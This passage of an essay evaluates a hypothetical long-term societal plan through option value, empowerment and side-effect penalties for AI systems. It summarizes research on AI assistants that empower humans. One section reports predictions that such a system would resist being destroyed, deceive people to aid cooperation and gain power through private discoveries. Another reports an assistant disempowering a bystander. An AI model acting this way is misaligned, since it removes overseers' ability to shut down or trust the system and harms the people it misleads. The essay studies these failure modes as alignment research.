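The residents' final verdict would be a hindsight evaluation by people the town had shaped, so the lobotomy objection applies to it. People who left would be more independent, but many would have left because they were unhappy, so their verdict would probably be too harsh.

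The organizers could reduce both problems by asking volunteers, before they move in, to agree to a second draw. After ten years, the draw would select 200 residents, whether or not they were happy in the town, to live outside it for two years before giving evidence. Living outside would test their acceptance of shared memory, just as a year's break from sharing would test Ruth's.

They would still remember other people's childhoods, so the town would continue to influence them. But a reviewer whose brother was among the 200 would know what he had been like before. She could read him the objections he wrote down twelve years earlier and hear how he answers them now.

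## Judging plans by the choices they leave open

A trial town cannot show reviewers whether life becomes tedious at age three hundred, or what it would be like for a whole country to share memories. If reviewers can't judge whether the forty-year plan's outcome is desirable, they could ask whether the people living under it will still be able to understand what is happening to them, object to it and change course. They would then approve a plan because it lets later, better-informed people choose, without needing an opinion on what those people should choose.

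Christiano and colleagues rely on a version of this idea. Their AI system keeps people safe and acquires "flexible influence", such as money, that people can use for almost any purpose once they have worked out what they want. The system therefore needs to know very little about what people in the far future will value. It can predict that they will be unhappy if they have lost all their power, whatever else they want. A hostile AI system would have to reason about gaining and keeping power for itself, and Christiano and colleagues hope a friendly one could use the same reasoning on people's behalf. They still want people in one possible future to judge another, partly because it might be easier for the system to make people delighted with their position than to give them real options.

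### What waiting is worth

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on a wild area. A society can preserve the land this year and still build there next year, but once it builds, it cannot get the wilderness back. They showed that this irreversibility gives even someone who cares only about the average result a reason to hesitate before building, if she expects to learn more.

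Suppose that an irreversible change is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80, and that refusing it is worth 0. Adopting it now is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−80) = 10.

If people wait, at a cost of 10, and learn which value is correct, they will adopt the change only if it is good. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40.

But if they can't learn anything without adopting the change, they will face the same gamble later and will have lost 10 by delaying, so waiting is worth 10 − 10 = 0.

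Most real inquiries fall somewhere in between. If a study gives the right answer with probability *q*, waiting for it and following its advice is worth

0.5 × *q* × 100 − 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × 80 − 10 = 90*q* − 50.

This is more than 10 only if *q* is above two-thirds. A study that was right 60 per cent of the time would be worth 4, so people would do better to adopt the change at once.

The case for waiting therefore requires people to learn enough before they commit themselves. They can watch a few large households to learn whether the members quarrel over the kitchen, but if Paul is right, they can't learn what shared memory is like without sharing memories. Volunteers who have tried it can say whether it is good, but reviewers who suspect that the experience has changed the volunteers' values may not trust the answer enough to make the wait worthwhile.

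Waiting must meet the same test, because it can also close off choices. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI progress speeds up. People who die of old age during the delay lose all their choices. Reviewers should therefore ask what they could still undo after refusing the plan, as well as after approving it.

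### Three measures on one example

A planner that searches for plans with many options needs some way to measure them. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the greatest influence that a person's actions could have on what happens later:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the later state, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can bring about. Someone who can bring about any of four states has 2 bits of empowerment.

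Victoria Krakovna and colleagues designed *relative reachability* to discourage AI systems from causing side effects. They compare the world after the system acts with a baseline, such as the world if it had done nothing, and penalize the system for every state that has become harder to reach:

penalty = average over states of max(R_baseline − R_after, 0),

where R is how easily a state can be reached, from 0 to 1.

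In *attainable utility preservation*, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli give an AI system a set of test goals besides its main task. They penalize any change in how well it could achieve them:

penalty = average over test goals of |V_after − V_baseline|,

where V is how well the system could achieve a goal. They penalize increases as well as decreases, which discourages the system from gathering power.

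Suppose there are eight possible kinds of household. A woman can choose among four of them today, including living alone and living with a partner. The other four, including households of three hundred people, do not exist yet. The planner runs the housing office and could already place her in any kind that is open. It has eight test goals, one for placing her in each kind. The result of every action is certain, so every R and V is either 0 or 1.

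| What the planner does | Her empowerment | Reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Closes two kinds | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Opens four new kinds | 3 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| Closes two kinds and opens two new ones | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Keeps four kinds open but chooses for her | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

The forty-year plan is most like closing two kinds and opening two new ones, because large households would replace small ones. Measured by empowerment, this is exactly as good as doing nothing. Both penalties would discourage it, but attainable utility preservation would discourage opening four new kinds and closing none just as much.

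Neither penalty registers a loss when the planner chooses for her, because she could still end up in any of the four kinds. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, prefer empowerment because a state can remain reachable even when a person's own actions no longer affect whether she reaches it.

### AI systems that try to increase people's choices

Some researchers have trained AI assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they help, so that the assistants don't have to guess what those people want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues used *effective empowerment*, which depends on what a person actually does rather than on the most she could do. They proved that if an assistant maximizes it over a long enough period, the person's average success at her own goals can't fall below a certain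 level. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that she could eventually reach every state. Neither assumption holds for people, whose goals cluster around things like health and companionship.

They tested the assistant with simulated cooks, not real people, in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot before adding one itself.

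In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to suggest only the predictable parts of a program and to stop when the programmer was likely to face a real choice. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to an ordinary assistant. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted less of what they had accepted.

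A planner could similarly handle routine matters and leave important decisions to people, but predictability would be a poor way to tell the two apart. Suppose it forecasts in year twelve that 97 per cent of residents will agree to open their memories. If it followed the coding assistant's rule, it might decide for them because their answer was easy to predict.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how many goals she could attain, refining a proposal from their *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal *g* that she might conceivably have, the AI system estimates her chance C_g of attaining it if she tried, allowing for delays and her own mistakes. With the value they recommend for one parameter, her power in bits is

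power = log₂ Σ C_g².

Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals she can rely on attaining. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, she has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham worked out how a system that favoured actions with a high total of such power would behave in simple mathematical models. It would limit the number of options it offered people, since they make more mistakes when they have very many. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and doesn't much mind waiting, it would ask her to confirm once and then obey. It could not delay forever, because she would then never reach her goal.

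Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The system would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. It might make people believe false things about one another if that helped them cooperate. It might also make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than it gave. An honest planner would not deceive people, but it could still prevent its own destruction and gain power through such discoveries. Heitzig and Potham want independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail. They have not yet tested it on real people.

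### Which freedoms matter

Counting options requires someone to decide what makes one option different from another. If the housing office painted front doors in 16 colours and counted each combination of colour and household separately, the woman's four kinds would become 64 options. Her empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 6, far more than if the planner opened all four new kinds. Empowerment is also a proxy, so a planner that maximized it would tend to sacrifice any freedom the measure left out.

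Heitzig and Potham took some inspiration from the *capability approach* of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who judges people's lives by what they are really able to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could eat. For Sen, freedom depends on how good the options are as well as how many there are. Someone choosing among three terrible things is less free than someone choosing among three excellent ones, because freedom matters when it lets people live in ways they have reason to value.

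The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, moving about freely, forming one's own idea of a good life, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She argued that everyone should have a minimum of each, and that more of one can't make up for the lack of another. Her list would rule out the locked households even if they offered their residents a thousand hobbies, whereas a count of options might rank them highly.

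The list is harder to apply to the rest of the forty-year plan. Its first item is being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length, but no length is normal if nobody ages. A 1992 version also included being able to live one's own life and nobody else's. That could be an objection to shared memory, though residents might reply that remembering someone else's life is not living it. Sen declined to fix a list and wanted people to settle such questions by public discussion.

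Judging plans by the choices they leave open therefore still requires values, but fewer of them. A reviewer who doesn't know whether shared memory is good can still be confident that being able to leave a household matters more than being able to choose the colour of its door.

### Options that cost other people theirs

Yang and colleagues tested what happens to bystanders when an assistant empowers one person. They generated hundreds of small grids in which a simulated user and a simulated bystander each pursued their own goal, while the assistant moved boxes to help the user. Compared with a randomly acting assistant, one trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what it could do. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the square the bystander needed and then stayed on that square. An assistant trained to infer the user's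 goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts when it could also freeze the bystander for three turns.

The researchers then had the assistant maximize the two people's combined empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this helped the bystander in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

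Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. In one version of their formula, a group's total is −log₂ Σ 2^(−power). Two people with 3 bits of power each have a total of 2 bits, but if one has 5 and the other 1, the total is about 0.9. If each has only 1 bit, nothing the planner gives one of them can make up for taking the other's bit. Nussbaum would probably welcome that protection, but its strength depends on a parameter that somebody has to choose.

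Some options, such as living among people with private memories, also exist only while enough other people make the same choice.

### Giving up options on purpose

People often want to close off options. Myers and colleagues mention that a family with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, and they don't want an AI assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. A couple who marry, or a woman who promises to keep her sister's secret, would lose something if they could not bind themselves.

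Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this better than a simple count of future states, because being married can be one of the goals a person is able to attain. A planner could therefore protect people's ability to make commitments and let them use it. But reviewers would need a much better reason to approve the forty-year plan than a woman needs to marry, because she mainly limits her own future, while they would be limiting everyone's, including that of people not yet born.

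Option value also depends on someone eventually choosing. In the worked example, waiting was worth 40 only because people would adopt the change if it turned out to be good. If they kept their options open forever, they would lose 10 and get nothing in return.

### Open gates that nobody uses

People can also keep all their formal choices but stop wanting to use them, or lose the skill to use them well. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems as they come to trust them. People could keep the vote and the right to refuse, but still do whatever those systems recommend. This could happen alongside the gradual loss of economic influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

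The formal measures can miss a plan that leaves an option open but removes people's wish to take it. Suppose a household's gates are always open and 2 per cent of residents leave each year. A resident who can freely stay or leave has 1 bit of empowerment from that choice. Heitzig and Potham would also count leaving as an option for her, because they estimate whether she would succeed if she wanted to leave. A plan that removed her wish to leave without locking the gates would not lower her score on either measure.

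Effective empowerment does fall when people stop using a choice. If each resident has a 2 per cent chance of leaving, the choice contributes only

−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits.

But it would fall just as far if the residents were happy at home. It would not distinguish a contented husband who never thinks of divorce from one who can no longer imagine living alone.

Reviewers could get better evidence from how residents reason. Each household could spend one month a year without the planner's advice and decide something important in that time, such as whether to take the next step of the plan. If residents could no longer explain the arguments against that step, they would have lost part of their ability to refuse it, even if the vote was fair. MacAskill suggests that AI advisers could help by encouraging people to reflect on their values instead of just giving them what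 they currently want. A planner that did this would have to avoid steering people towards its own conclusions.

### Aiming for a good position to choose from

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society should aim for a position from which it can reach an excellent future, without first deciding what that future is. He calls this position *viatopia* and compares it to the higher ground lost travellers climb to see where to go. The long reflection would be one version of it. He contrasts viatopia with aiming at a fixed ideal, which has often gone badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as Popper recommended. MacAskill doubts that people could use Popper's method to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

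MacAskill draws on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests a society similarly needs wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It should also keep many futures possible, help people reflect, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

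The idea of a viatopia partly answers the objection that keeping options open prevents people from committing themselves, because a viatopia is a stage on the way to something else. One reader of the essay preferred a society that always stays open to change, in case a final state that looks excellent is really a narrow one. The idea also gives some guidance about which options to protect, since options that help people think and correct mistakes take priority over choices such as the colour of a front door.

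The formal definition of viatopia is less useful to a reviewer. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Forethought's footnoted version of the essay, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth nothing would qualify, because its expected value is 60. A reviewer who could work out these values could use them to judge the plan directly, without considering the options it leaves open.

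She can use MacAskill's list of conditions, though some may conflict with others. Making the right to leave a household almost impossible to repeal would protect residents in year thirty from being talked out of it, but it would also take the decision about whether to keep that right away from them. Ending ageing would give most people far more time to reflect and change their minds, but it could also keep the same people in power for centuries.

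The list is most useful for asking the planner to revise its proposal. The reviewer could ask whether it can store shared memories outside the brain for the first twenty years, so that anyone who leaves can take back her own memories and give back everyone else's. If it can, but this version would take five years longer, the reviewer could decide whether the chance to turn back is worth the delay without knowing whether shared memory is good. She would also need to ask how many people would take back their memories and, if almost none would, whether they would still remember why someone might want to.
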